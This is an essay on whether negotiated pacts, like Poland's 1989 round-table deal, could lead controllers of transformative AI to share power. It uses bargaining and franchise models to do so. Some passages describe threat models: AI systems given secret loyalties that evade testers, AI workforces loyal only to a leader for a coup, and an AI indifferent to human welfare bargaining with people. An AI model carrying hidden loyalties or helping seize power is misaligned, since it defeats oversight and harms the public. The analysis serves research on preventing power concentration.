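# Could Pact-Style Bargains Lead the Controllers of Transformative AI to Share Power?

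## What a pact is and what it would mean for those who control AI

In the study of political change, a pact is a negotiated agreement in which the holders of power accept limits on it in return for guarantees. Several authoritarian governments of the 1970s and 1980s ended this way. Generals and party secretaries gave up control of the state, and their opponents let them keep their property, their liberty or some of their offices. The controllers of transformative AI could conceivably make a similar bargain. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and a controller is any person, firm or state that decides how to train the most capable AI systems, what to use them for and who gets access. Political scientists developed the theory of pacts for dictatorships, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy,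 and its strength depends heavily on how the two cases differ.

The standard definition of a pact comes from Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter's 1986 comparative study of the end of authoritarian regimes. *The Legacy of Transitions* (Encarnación 2003) starts from this definition, in which a select set of actors agrees on new rules for the exercise of power, based on "mutual guarantees" for the vital interests of everyone who signs. Each side could hurt the other and promises not to. For example, the army promises not to stage a coup, and the opposition promises not to call a general strike or put the officers on trial. Such an exchange makes sense when each side needs the other and neither can impose what it wants.

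A pact differs from three other ways power changes. In a revolution, the opposition removes the rulers and owes them nothing. In a reform imposed from above, the rulers are strong enough to write the new rules alone, and their opponents can accept them or stay out. A policy concession is a smaller change, in which the ruler raises wages or frees some prisoners but can reverse the decision later.

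Much of what AI companies have offered so far looks like a policy concession. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, discusses the "constitution" in which the AI company Anthropic set out how its model Claude should behave. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document, and can rewrite it at will. No outside party bargained for it or can hold the company to it, so it is not a pact in O'Donnell and Schmitter's sense.

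### Poland in 1989

In 1988 strikes spread through communist Poland. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Introductory Essay*, General Wojciech Jaruzelski could not force the strikers back to work and had no support from Moscow. He agreed to talks with Solidarity, the trade union his government had banned. The talks ran from 6 February to 5 April 1989.

The Institute of National Remembrance's *June elections the swan song of the Polish communism* reports that the negotiators reserved 299 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house, or 65 percent, for the Communists and their allied parties. They agreed to hold free elections for the other 161 seats, among candidates without a party, and for all 100 seats of a new Senate. They also created a presidency with broad powers and had a joint session of the two chambers choose the president, The Christian Science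 Monitor reported at the time. The Communist bloc would hold a majority in that session, 299 of the 560 votes, even if it won no Senate seats. In return, according to EBSCO, Solidarity promised not to call strikes and to support a radical austerity programme.

Solidarity won 160 of the 161 open Sejm seats and 92 of the 100 Senate seats in the first round of voting in June. After the second round it held all 161 and 99 Senate seats, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center's *Solidarity Comes to Power*. Voters also rejected nearly all the candidates on the national list, which covered 35 reserved seats and included the prime minister and the ministers of defence and the interior. This left 33 of the ruling coalition's guaranteed seats empty. Solidarity agreed to let the coalition fill them in the second round because its leaders remembered martial law and feared that the Communists would turn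 to violence again. The Institute of National Remembrance calls this a clear violation of the law. The party's remaining capacity for force, rather than the law, upheld this part of the bargain.

It did not uphold the rest for long. Jaruzelski became president on 19 July, but on 24 August Tadeusz Mazowiecki became the first non-communist prime minister. The Communists and their allies had received every Sejm seat they were promised, but reserved seats protect a ruling group only while their holders stay loyal. Some of the bloc's deputies owed their victories to local Solidarity groups, and the bloc broke up. The ACE Project, a reference site on elections, judges that the new parliament, elected for four years, was obsolete as early as 1990.

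Poland is a famous success, but it is a poor guide to how often pacts succeed. In *Preconditions for pacted transitions from authoritarian rule*, Iakovlev collected 45 attempts at a pact since 1974. Twenty-nine led to democracy, nine collapsed, and seven produced an agreement but no democracy. He counted only episodes in which the two sides held at least one round of talks, so his figures leave out every ruler who refused to negotiate. Whether the controllers of AI would negotiate at all is a large part of the question.

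A successful pact does not always spread power widely, either. Encarnación reviews a long line of critics who object that a few powerful people make these deals in private. One of them, Adam Przeworski, warned that pacts can become "cartels of incumbents against contenders", and the agreements of the 1950s in Venezuela and Colombia did produce stable but highly exclusionary regimes. Encarnación thinks the critics overgeneralize. Spain settled almost every step of its transition by elite bargaining and still became a solid democracy, which he credits to the range of groups that took part and to parties with deep roots among the public. AI pacts could also be exclusionary. Two leading companies and one government could divide power among themselves, and their agreement would fit the definition of a pact without giving anyone else more power.

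### Five conditions and three guarantees

Five conditions help explain why Jaruzelski's government, which had already crushed Solidarity once, bargained with it in 1989. Each condition needs a separate test in the case of AI.

The government depended on mass cooperation because it needed people to go to work, and they had stopped. It also faced a crisis and wanted part of the opposition to share responsibility for the state of the country. The ruling group was split between softliners, who were willing to concede something, and hardliners, who opposed concessions and might have called off the talks if Solidarity had asked for too much. Biekart (2015) quotes O'Donnell and Schmitter, who distinguish softliners by their growing awareness that the regime will soon need some form of electoral legitimation. The main foreign pressure was that Moscow would not back a crackdown.

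The last condition is uncertainty about future strength. Before the vote, one senior Communist worried that his party's victory would be too crushing, while another had predicted as early as March that it would suffer a dramatic defeat. Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's leader, called a clean sweep of the Senate a dream. If the party leaders had known the result in advance, they would surely have asked for better terms or refused to make a deal.

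All five conditions held in Poland at once, so the case cannot show which of them led to the pact or whether a pact needs all five.

The guarantees that rulers get in exchange also take a few recurring forms. Equity, in the broad sense used here, is a secure claim to wealth: an old elite keeps its land and factories, or the founders of an AI company keep their shares. Immunity protects people from prosecution or lawsuits over what they did while in charge. A reserved role is an office or a block of seats that its holders keep even if they lose a vote, such as the 299 seats in the Sejm. Rulers lose less by giving way when they have such guarantees, so the guarantees matter most where the other side has little power to compel them, which may well be the situation with AI.

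### Who the controllers are

Inside a company, the chief executive usually decides what to build and release, the board can dismiss the chief executive, and the main shareholders supply money and in most companies elect the board. Some AI companies have added other bodies. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that is eventually supposed to choose a majority of its board, although Free Systems noted in 2026 that the company still selected the members. An outsider who wants a pact with such a company has to find out who can commit the company to it. Governments are also controllers where they own or direct AI systems, especially military ones. Because they can regulate and tax the companies too, they can bargain both as controllers and with controllers.

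Free Systems points out that people use "AI dictatorship" for different threats. A company could grow too powerful for anyone to regulate, or a state could use AI to make opposition impossible. The essay also covers AI systems that pursue their own goals, a problem that a bargain between human parties would not settle. People in the industry have long worried about companies gaining too much power. In 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Elon Musk were already bargaining among themselves over power that none of them had yet. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to.

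No AI company has abolished elections, and courts can still rule against these firms, legislatures can pass laws that bind them, and customers can leave. Much of their power is still potential. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar notes that no company today earns as much as 1 percent of global output and that no country earns more than a quarter. She worries that if AI systems replaced most human labour, a small group could carry out huge projects without having to persuade a workforce that the projects were acceptable. She also lists reasons this might not happen, including strong competition between developers and slower progress than the companies expect.

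A dictator who signs a pact gives up power he already holds, while an AI controller would be giving up power he may hold later. That makes the promise easy to make today but also tempting to break. Economists call this a commitment problem, and it can cause a deal to fail even when the deal would help both sides.

The other change is that the public can already limit companies through legislation, without offering them anything in return. A democracy does not normally give a chemical company reserved seats in exchange for accepting pollution rules, and it is fair to ask why AI companies should get better treatment. The answer depends on how long legislation can constrain them. Free Systems argues that a developer with a decisive lead in capability might outthink its regulators and outmanoeuvre its competitors, so society must set constraints before the capability arrives. If that is right,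 a pact is worth considering where a legislature cannot act in time or cannot reach the controller, as with a foreign company or the government itself. Where ordinary law still works, there is much less reason to offer concessions in return for consent.

### Four levels of sharing

"Sharing power" can mean very little or a great deal. Four levels help to compare one bargain with another:

1. Information: outsiders learn what the controller is doing, for example through access to safety tests and internal deliberations.
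2. Money: outsiders receive part of the profits.
3. A veto: outsiders can stop or delay a decision.
4. Joint decision: outsiders vote on what the controller does and can put forward plans of their own.

Sharing money ranks above sharing information because the controller gives up more. But even a large payment should not be counted as a large transfer of power, because it gives the recipients no say in decisions. A government that collected half of an AI company's profits could still be unable to stop a dangerous release.

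The proposal in Free Systems' essay shows how the levels combine. Anthropic would set up an external board of five to seven members and give it information, through a contractual right to see safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. In a stronger version, the board would also have a veto, though a weak one because it expires. After a vote of its members or a petition from employees, the board could delay any deployment by 90 days pending an independent review. Solidarity's deal gave it more power on paper. Its 161 of 460 seats, just over a third, were enough to block anything that needed a two-thirds vote in the lower house, but far too few to pass a law alone.

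### Leverage in numbers

How much a controller gives up depends on what each side could expect without a deal. Suppose a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI systems of its time, bargains with a government over a new system. If they cooperate, the system brings benefits worth 100 units in total. If the talks fail, the developer launches a reduced version and gets 50, while the government gets 10. This pair of outcomes is called the disagreement point. Cooperation yields a surplus of 40 over the combined 60 they would get without a deal. Splitting the surplus evenly, a common assumption in bargaining theory, gives the developer 70 and the government 30.

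Leverage is the ability to harm the other side or withhold something it needs. Suppose the government can refuse the permits for the developer's power supply. Refusal would cut the developer's outcome without a deal from 50 to 20 and the government's from 10 to 6. If the developer believes the government would refuse, the disagreement point moves even if the government never does, and the same even split now gives the developer 57 and the government 43. But the developer may doubt the threat, because carrying it out would also hurt the government.

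| Situation | Developer, no deal | Government, no deal | Surplus | Developer, with deal | Government, with deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leverage | 50 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Government can refuse permits | 20 | 6 | 74 | 57 | 43 |
| Developer can manage alone | 90 | 4 | 6 | 93 | 7 |

In general, if cooperation is worth *V*, and without a deal the controller would get *c* and the other side *p*, the controller gets (*V* + *c* − *p*) / 2 from the bargain. Anything that lowers *c* or raises *p* gives the other side a larger share.

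The example assumes that both parties can benefit at once, which is often not true of power. If each cared only about ranking above the other, every gain for one would be a loss for the other, leaving no surplus to divide. Bargains over power work when the parties also want things they can both enjoy. In Poland, these included ending the strikes and avoiding bloodshed. For AI, they might include avoiding a catastrophic accident.

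In the table's last row, the developer has its own power supply and AI systems that do most of its work. It would do nearly as well without a deal as with one, so it offers the government almost nothing. If its outcome without a deal rose to 96 while the government's stayed at 4, the surplus would be zero and the developer would have no reason to sign.

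## Why ruling groups have conceded power: the Acemoglu–Robinson model

A government facing a wave of strikes can raise wages to get people back to work without giving up any power. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, asks why some governments have given up power instead. In the nineteenth century, rich minorities in much of western Europe gave the vote to poorer majorities who were likely to tax them. British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elites feared revolution, and that payments alone could not remove the danger because the poor had no reason to expect the payments to last.

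### Why a payment may not be enough

In the model, a small elite governs a large number of citizens who cannot vote. The citizens could overthrow the elite if enough of them acted together, but they usually cannot organise this. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) names wars, harvest failures and depressions as events that can briefly give them the opportunity. Their earlier paper, *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), concentrates on recessions, when both sides have less output to lose from turmoil.

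When the citizens are able to revolt, the elite can use force, pay them off or hand over power. If paying works, it usually costs the elite less than handing over power. But the citizens know that they may be unable to revolt next year, and that the elite will then have no reason to keep paying. Today they have de facto power, which comes from what they are able to do. The vote would give them de jure power, which comes from formal rules and tends to last longer. With it they could set taxes themselves even in years when they could not revolt.

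The payments have a commitment problem. The citizens reject the deal at the start because the elite will later be able to break it and will gain by doing so. The citizens would doubt even a ruler who sincerely means to keep paying, since he cannot bind his successors or himself.

### The condition for revolt

Suppose each citizen earns *y* a year when the elite pays nothing. The largest payment the elite can offer adds *g* in any year when it pays, and a revolt would give each citizen *r* a year for ever, after allowing for the damage. Citizens care somewhat less about the future, so they value income next year at β times the same income today, where β is below 1. The threat returns each year with probability *q*, and the elite pays only in years when there is a threat. In such a year the citizens revolt if

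*r* > *y* + [1 − β(1 − *q*)] × *g*

This is the condition in Acemoglu's lectures *Political Economy of Institutions and Development* (2026), in simpler symbols. The expression in square brackets is the fraction of a permanent payment that the elite can credibly offer. It equals 1 if the threat returns every year and shrinks as the threat becomes rarer.

The illustrative values are *y* = 40, *g* = 20, *r* = 55 and β = 0.9. The table converts each offer into the steady yearly income that would be worth the same to a citizen.

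| Offer | Fraction of *g* that is credible | Equivalent steady income | Do citizens revolt for 55? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, *q* = 0.9 | 0.91 | 58.2 | No |
| Payments, *q* = 0.1 | 0.19 | 43.8 | Yes |
| Payments, *q* = 0 | 0.10 | 42 | Yes |
| The vote, if it lasts | 1 | 60 | No |

When *q* is 0.9, the elite can stay in power by paying about 16.5 in each threat year, which is less than the maximum of 20. When *q* is 0.1, even the maximum is too little because the citizens expect to receive it only about one year in ten, so only giving them the vote prevents a revolt. In this example, payments are enough only when *q* is above about 0.72.

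So citizens win money when they can threaten the elite frequently, but are more likely to win democratic institutions when they can do so only rarely. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century, responded with a welfare state, while Britain and France, where labour was less organised, extended the vote. Germany doesn't fit the model neatly, because all men over 25 could vote there after 1870, although parliament could not appoint ministers and landlords controlled voting in the countryside. Democracy came only in 1919, after military defeat.

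The single cut-off is also a simplification. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected the 2000 paper, and Acemoglu's current lectures include a middle range in which the elite extends the vote only with some probability and revolts sometimes happen. The lectures also relax the assumption that the elite never pays in quiet years. Citizens could punish a broken promise by revolting at the next opportunity. This threat lets the elite credibly promise more, but it is weak if the next opportunity is far away.

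A rare threat makes payments less convincing but repression more affordable, because the elite bears the cost of repression only in threat years and the cost of democracy every year. The lectures' formula implies that at *q* = 0.1 the elite would still choose repression over extending the vote if a year of repression cost five times as much as a year of democracy. When threats are rare, citizens therefore gain the vote only if repression is very expensive or unlikely to work.

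### What the model says about guarantees

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), written for the prize Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, considers a version of the model in which promises are binding and the elite never has to give up power. The two sides agree to avoid a revolt and stop wasteful taxation, and the citizens give the elite part of what they save. The Academy adds in a footnote that if bargaining came first, the elite could instead extend the vote in exchange for compensation and end up equally well off. This second deal closely resembles a pact with a guarantee of wealth, but it depends on an enforceable promise.

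Former rulers also face a commitment problem when nothing enforces the bargain. Citizens may offer to compensate an elite for stepping down, but they have no incentive to pay once it has done so. In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2001 model, the ability to mount a coup during a recession protects the old elite. A democratic majority that fears a coup keeps taxes low during recessions, and low taxes become more credible the more often the threat returns. Similarly, Poland's Communists recovered their 33 empty seats in 1989 because Solidarity still feared they could use force.

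The model fits pacts badly in one respect, because democratization in it is all or nothing. In the 2000 paper, a reform that leaves the poor in a minority does nothing to make the elite's promises more credible. Solidarity's 161 of 460 seats still had value, because a minority can block some decisions, use a parliament to organise, and win over members of the other side. A partial transfer of power can therefore matter more than the model implies, although it is easier to reverse than a full one.

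### How well the evidence fits

The original evidence for the model was historical. Earl Grey, who introduced Britain's reform bill in 1831, told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots in Hyde Park came a year before the 1867 reform, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Statements like Grey's are weaker evidence than they look, because a politician who wanted reform for other reasons would still have told a conservative parliament that the alternative was revolution.

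Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the idea on two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938. Because reform can calm or encourage a country's own unrest, they measured the threat by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, on the theory that news of a revolution next door makes a ruler fear one at home. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015) recounts, for instance, that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all reformed after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. According to Acemoglu, the regressions relate the share of adults with the vote to this outside threat, allowing for the previous level of suffrage, fixed differences between countries and shocks common to all countries in a given year.

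Aidt and Jensen found robust evidence consistent with the threat hypothesis and some sign that war also led to reform. An earlier version of the paper, *Workers of the world, unite!*, found little support for modernization theory, which holds that countries become democratic as they develop. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report similar patterns in Africa and in the British reform of 1832 in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. The main weakness of using revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure the threat is that they spread ideas as well as fear. A king might extend the vote after a revolution abroad because his ministers had come to favour reform.

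These studies test whether threats lead to reform, but not the model's stranger prediction that frequent threats lead to less of it. Dower, Finkel, Gehlbach and Nafziger tested that prediction in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018), using the local assemblies that the Russian government created in 1864. They compared peasants' representation in each district with the frequency of peasant unrest in the preceding decade. Records of unrest are incomplete, and other local conditions could affect both unrest and representation, so they used the history of serfdom and religious divisions to isolate differences in unrest. Peasants received less representation where unrest had been more frequent, as the model predicts. However, the pattern of redistribution in later years did not fit the model's commitment mechanism, so something else may explain why these peasants received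 less representation.

The model also has a mixed fit with more recent transitions. Haggard and Kaufman examined each transition from 1980 to 2000 in *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012) and found conflict between elites and masses over distribution in just over half. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reads the wider literature more favourably. It calls such conflict a common feature of transitions and sees strong evidence that reforms follow temporary economic slumps and are more likely after mass mobilization. These descriptions can both be true, because pressure from below often precedes a concession even though a large minority of rulers seem to have conceded without much of it.

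Ansell and Samuels explain many of those cases differently in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014). In their account, the main conflict is between the people who control the state and newly rich groups who do not. A rising industrial or commercial class pushes for representation because it fears that an unaccountable government will seize its property. The pressure comes from this class, though the poor may also gain the vote. They find that democratization is more likely as income inequality rises, which often means that new fortunes are growing, and less likely where a few families own most of the land.

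If this account applies to AI, pressure to share power is more likely to come from wealthy groups outside the controlling firms, such as other industries that depend on AI, than from mass protest. These groups might win protection for themselves and leave the public with very little.

### When the threat will never return

Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 paper uses *q* = 0 only as an end point in a proof, but it could also describe a real situation in which citizens can threaten their rulers today and never again, for example because AI will soon do the work of the employees and soldiers those rulers depend on. In the numerical example, a last payment is then worth a steady income of only 42, compared with 55 from revolt, while the vote is still worth 60. Taken literally, the model predicts that rulers will respond to the final threat by conceding institutions such as the vote, provided that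 repression is too costly.

The prediction depends on the 2000 paper's assumption that the elite cannot take the vote back once it has granted it, because excluding people becomes difficult after they have formed parties. France nevertheless took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, two years after introducing universal male suffrage, and had a coup in 1851.

If citizens expect to lose the vote as soon as the danger passes, it is worth no more to them than a single payment. With the numbers above, they would prefer the vote to a revolt only if they expected to keep it for at least 14 years. The elite is also more tempted to take the vote back if it expects no further threat. In the 2001 model, an elite that seizes power in a coup may have to give it up again at the next revolutionary threat, but without another threat, a successful coup wins power for good. Repression also becomes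 more attractive, since it has to succeed only once. At *q* = 0, the elite would accept a year of repression costing up to ten times as much as a year of democracy.

Whether institutions would hold depends on where their strength comes from. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) argue that the effect of institutions depends on how de jure and de facto power interact. In Acemoglu's presentation of their model, the citizens' power in any year is

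ω + η

where ω varies from year to year and reflects the citizens' numbers and organisation, and η is a fixed bonus that they receive only in a democracy. The elite can spend money on lobbying, bribery or private force to outweigh the total. In the basic version it spends just enough extra under democracy to cancel η, so the elite gets its preferred economic policies as often as before. Acemoglu's example of formal rights with little effect is the American South after the Civil War, where Black citizens gained freedom and the vote but repression and low-wage labour continued. The result changes if democracy limits what elites can buy, or if η is so large that competing with it is not worth the money.

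If ω falls to zero for good, the equation still leaves the citizens with η. But the model assumes η without explaining it. Suppose officials respect election results only because ignoring them would bring millions of people onto the streets. Then η depends on ω and would disappear with it. η could survive if other powerful parties had their own reasons to enforce the rules, such as rival factions that used elections to settle their disputes, or foreign states that would punish a coup. Acemoglu leaves the general question open, asking his students what a constitution means and why elites do not reverse a transition to democracy. The European suffrage reforms cannot show whether η would survive without ω, because the rulers who granted them still needed workers and soldiers afterwards and still faced the possibility of another revolt.

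## Dependence on workers, officials and soldiers, and how AI reduces it

Rulers have usually needed people to work and pay taxes, officials to carry out decisions, and soldiers and police to deal with anyone who refuses. Much of ω, the citizens' power in Acemoglu's equation, comes from the chance that many of these people will refuse at the same time. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar described labour as a valuable good that nobody can seize. A government can lock people up but cannot take their ability to work. She expects AI to eventually do most or all human work, which might leave most people with nothing valuable to withhold.

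The three kinds of dependence could end at different times. A government, for example, might replace its tax inspectors with AI long before it could replace its infantry. Companies differ from governments here because they don't have armies.

### Labour and taxes

Strikes, like those that led Poland's government to negotiate, are one way people deliberately use economic power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, list others, such as boycotting a company or preferring to work in certain industries. They put more weight on the influence people have without trying to use it. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of output. Such an economy consists mostly of people making things for other people, so firms and governments have reason to keep the population healthy and able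 to work even when nobody threatens a strike or boycott.

A government funded by income tax also loses money when its citizens are ill, badly educated or out of work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI with oil. Resource-rich states often neglect their citizens because their money comes from natural resources rather than taxes on work, and Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to lose interest in ordinary people for the same reason. Resource wealth does not always ruin institutions that were already strong, however. Norway was a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. But Norway still needed workers and soldiers, whereas a government with AI might not.

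To make strikes harmless, AI would have to do nearly all the work in the economy, including repairs and deliveries. If it did 95 percent, the people doing the other 5 percent might still be able to halt everything. AI would also have to generate revenue that the government could collect. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects income tax receipts to fall just as more people need welfare payments. The government would have to tax companies and capital instead, and he thinks this would require a deal giving AI companies a say in government spending. That would also be a bargain over power, but the government would be the one making concessions. In a more extreme case, a rich family converts its car factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house. The family sells nothing and hires nobody, so there are no transactions to tax.

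People can lose influence through ordinary competition, without anyone planning it, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to a faster one that does not. Companies that profit from replacing workers use their wealth to push for policies that favour replacing more, and young people have less reason to train for work that AI may soon do. In the milder version, people stay rich through share ownership or welfare payments but lose influence over what the economy produces. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

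Drago and Laine describe how this might happen in a large office-based company. The firm first hires fewer graduates and then none. It lays off junior staff, using a recession as an excuse, and later replaces managers from the bottom up until only the top executives remain. The early stages matter for workers' leverage because a hiring freeze takes nothing from current employees. A union would find it hard to call a strike over posts the company never filled, and it would have fewer members by the time the layoffs came.

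### Administration

In March 1920 the politician Wolfgang Kapp and mutinous troops seized Berlin and declared a new government. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, officials at the central bank would not pay out money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days. Officials usually refuse more quietly, by delaying, asking for a written order, warning a journalist or resigning.

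AI would remove this constraint if it could do the officials' work and would obey orders that officials would refuse. Most of that work is reading, writing and making decisions at a desk, so dependence on officials may well be the first of the three kinds to end. Whether the AI systems obey depends on who trains them and how. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three dangers: leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to them, someone could build in a secret loyalty that testers fail to find, or a few people could keep the capabilities most useful for seizing power to themselves. A president who had replaced reluctant officials with personally loyal AI systems would not face the resistance that stopped Kapp.

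Developers could instead train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, so a government that relied on those systems would face refusals like those it might get from reluctant officials. However, whoever controls a model can retrain it whenever they like, much faster than anyone could retrain a civil service. Outside checks can also have side effects. Hadshar gave Qureshi the example of audits that look for secret loyalties, which would make it harder for a company to stage a coup but would also stop a well-meaning company from hiding a way to switch off systems that a government was misusing.

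Politicians also depend on voters, but Hadshar doubts that elections alone would preserve much popular power. In her scenario for the United States, everyone keeps the vote. Party insiders choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies, and the candidates compete to offer the best handouts to a public without jobs, while a small group decides on foreign policy and investment. Citizens would still have the formal rights behind Acemoglu's η, but these rights would no longer give them much influence.

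### Enforcement

Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. In August 1991 Communist hardliners tried to take back control of the Soviet Union, but their forces would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. The more soldiers a ruler needs, the more likely some of them are to sympathise with protesters.

AI can reduce the number in two ways. One is surveillance, which lets a government find organisers before a crowd forms. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues on local governments in China, which bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and then succeeded in reducing unrest. China has exported the technology to many other countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. The Chinese evidence concerns local unrest under an already strong government, so it does not show that cameras could have contained something like the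 Polish strikes.

The other way to reduce dependence on soldiers is to replace them. The US Department of Defense, for example, set up its Replicator initiative to field thousands of autonomous systems. Such weapons still need people to supply and repair them. A ruler with an army of drones would depend less on infantry and more on mechanics, who would be easier to watch and to pay well because there would be fewer of them.

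Companies rely on the state's police and courts to protect their data centres, so this form of dependence constrains governments directly but companies only through governments.

### How much dependence is enough?

All three constraints can weaken without vanishing, so it matters how much dependence must remain for people to get a good deal. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) answers this for a bargain between humanity and an AI that places no value on human welfare. Mohseni adds that if AI remains a tool, the bargain is instead with the people who control it, and the question is how much they care about everyone else. The description below follows that second reading and calls those people the controller.

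People receive a share *x* of one unit of resources, and the controller keeps the rest. The controller can produce at full capacity as long as people get at least *x̄*, the share that sustains human labour and institutions. If they get less, its productivity drops to a fraction θ of the full level. θ measures the controller's independence from people, ranging from 0 (it can produce nothing without them) to 1 (it does not need them).

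People's welfare is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is their share of resources and *s* is the productivity of resources in their hands. Before AI, they had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. AI raises *s*, so they can now be as well off as before with a smaller share, *x_h* = 1/*s*. Mohseni's own figures use *s* = 3. With the more optimistic *s* = 5, people need a share of 0.2.

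Without a deal, the controller keeps the whole unit but uses it at a fraction θ of full productivity. With a deal, it uses 1 − *x* at full productivity. It gains from the deal only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ, so it will never give people as much as 1 − θ. People need more than *x_h*, and the share must also be at least *x̄*. A deal that leaves both sides better off therefore exists only if

θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x_h*)

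This condition is the first part of Mohseni's Proposition 1. It does not include the controller's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources, because capability multiplies the value of both options equally. A far more capable AI that still needed people just as much would not change their position under this condition.

Suppose *x̄* is 0.05 and *x_h* is 0.2. A good deal is then possible if θ is below 0.8. If θ is 0.9, the controller will give up at most 0.1, half of what people need. Their welfare would be about 0.39, or 62 percent of its level before AI.

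People may also be able to damage the controller if the talks fail, for instance by shutting down its facilities. Mohseni measures this damage, γ, as a fraction of what the controller could produce with all the resources at full productivity. The most the controller will give then rises to 1 − θ + γ.

| Independence θ | Cost of conflict γ | Most the controller will give | Share people need | Can people do as well as before AI? |
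|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.2 | No |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.2 | No |

With γ at 0.15, both sides would accept any share between 0.2 and 0.25, even though θ is 0.9. The controller would be signing under threat, since it would do better with no one to bargain with. Mohseni does not count this as a mutually beneficial relationship, but it could still be a pact. It would also be fragile, because if the controller's capability doubled while the damage people could do stayed the same, γ would halve to 0.075 and the deal would no longer be possible.

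Meeting the condition does not guarantee a good deal either. A controller with nearly all the bargaining power gives people only enough to keep them working or what they would have after a conflict, whichever is more. If a conflict would cost people half their former welfare, then with the numbers above they would end up with exactly half, even if the controller could produce nothing without them. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of values and found that the condition held in 62 percent of them, but people came out ahead without any goodwill from the controller in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

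The model is more pessimistic than reality in assuming that the controller cares about no one else. But it is too optimistic in counting people as well off if they have enough resources, whether or not they have any say in what the controller does. It is also too optimistic in treating them as a single party, because groups that compete to supply the same thing lose their leverage unless they unite to control a chokepoint.

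### How long the window stays open

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), agreements to share power after AI matches human abilities may be feasible only if people work on them before AI greatly accelerates research. Then, a century of technological progress might take less than a decade, while negotiators and legislatures would still work at human speed. Mohseni likewise thinks a binding promise is most likely to work if people obtain it while they still have leverage.

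The chance for a good deal could end well before controllers are fully independent. Mohseni describes an illustrative path along which an AI's independence, θ, and its bargaining power rise together. People on this path need a third of the resources, so a good deal remains possible until θ reaches two thirds. But they fall below their old level of welfare when θ is only about one third, because the AI is by then a much stronger bargainer.

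Nobody measures θ directly. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still depends on people. The share of national output that goes to workers is a rough substitute. Kulveit and colleagues describe this share as remarkably stable in the United States for over a century, whereas Carvalho cites research finding that it has fallen to its lowest level since the Great Depression. Either way, employers still pay a great deal for work they evidently cannot do without. But the measure may give little warning, because a firm that could replace its workers next year still pays them this year.

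AI capability is changing much faster. In April 2025 Drago and Laine cited a finding by the research organisation METR that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Most of these tasks involve software, so they are better evidence of capability than of independence from human workers. A system that can write a complex program still needs someone to replace a failed electrical transformer. Drago and Laine also expect regulation, high costs, sceptical managers and unions to slow adoption.

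Forecasts vary widely and keep changing. In February 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in mid-2030, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. By July 2026, the date on Metaculus's list of AGI questions was October 2032. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whom Carvalho quotes, wrote in 2023 that AI was more likely to lower many people's wages than to create a future with no work at all. Carvalho considers a much worse outcome unlikely but increasingly worth preparing for. None of these forecasts gives a date when controllers will stop needing people, which would also depend on how fast they could build robots, power stations and weapons. It seems possible that they will need people for another five years, or for another thirty.

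People might also react before they lose this leverage. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. He expects the mere anticipation of very powerful AI to provoke mobilisation and conflict, perhaps on a scale that changes how AI develops. The Acemoglu–Robinson model has a similar implication, since citizens who are about to lose their last threat have a strong reason to act on it. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that people would coordinate in time, because companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Jedlička makes a good case that people would resist, but he doesn't make a good case that their resistance would succeed.

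### Reasons the dependence might last

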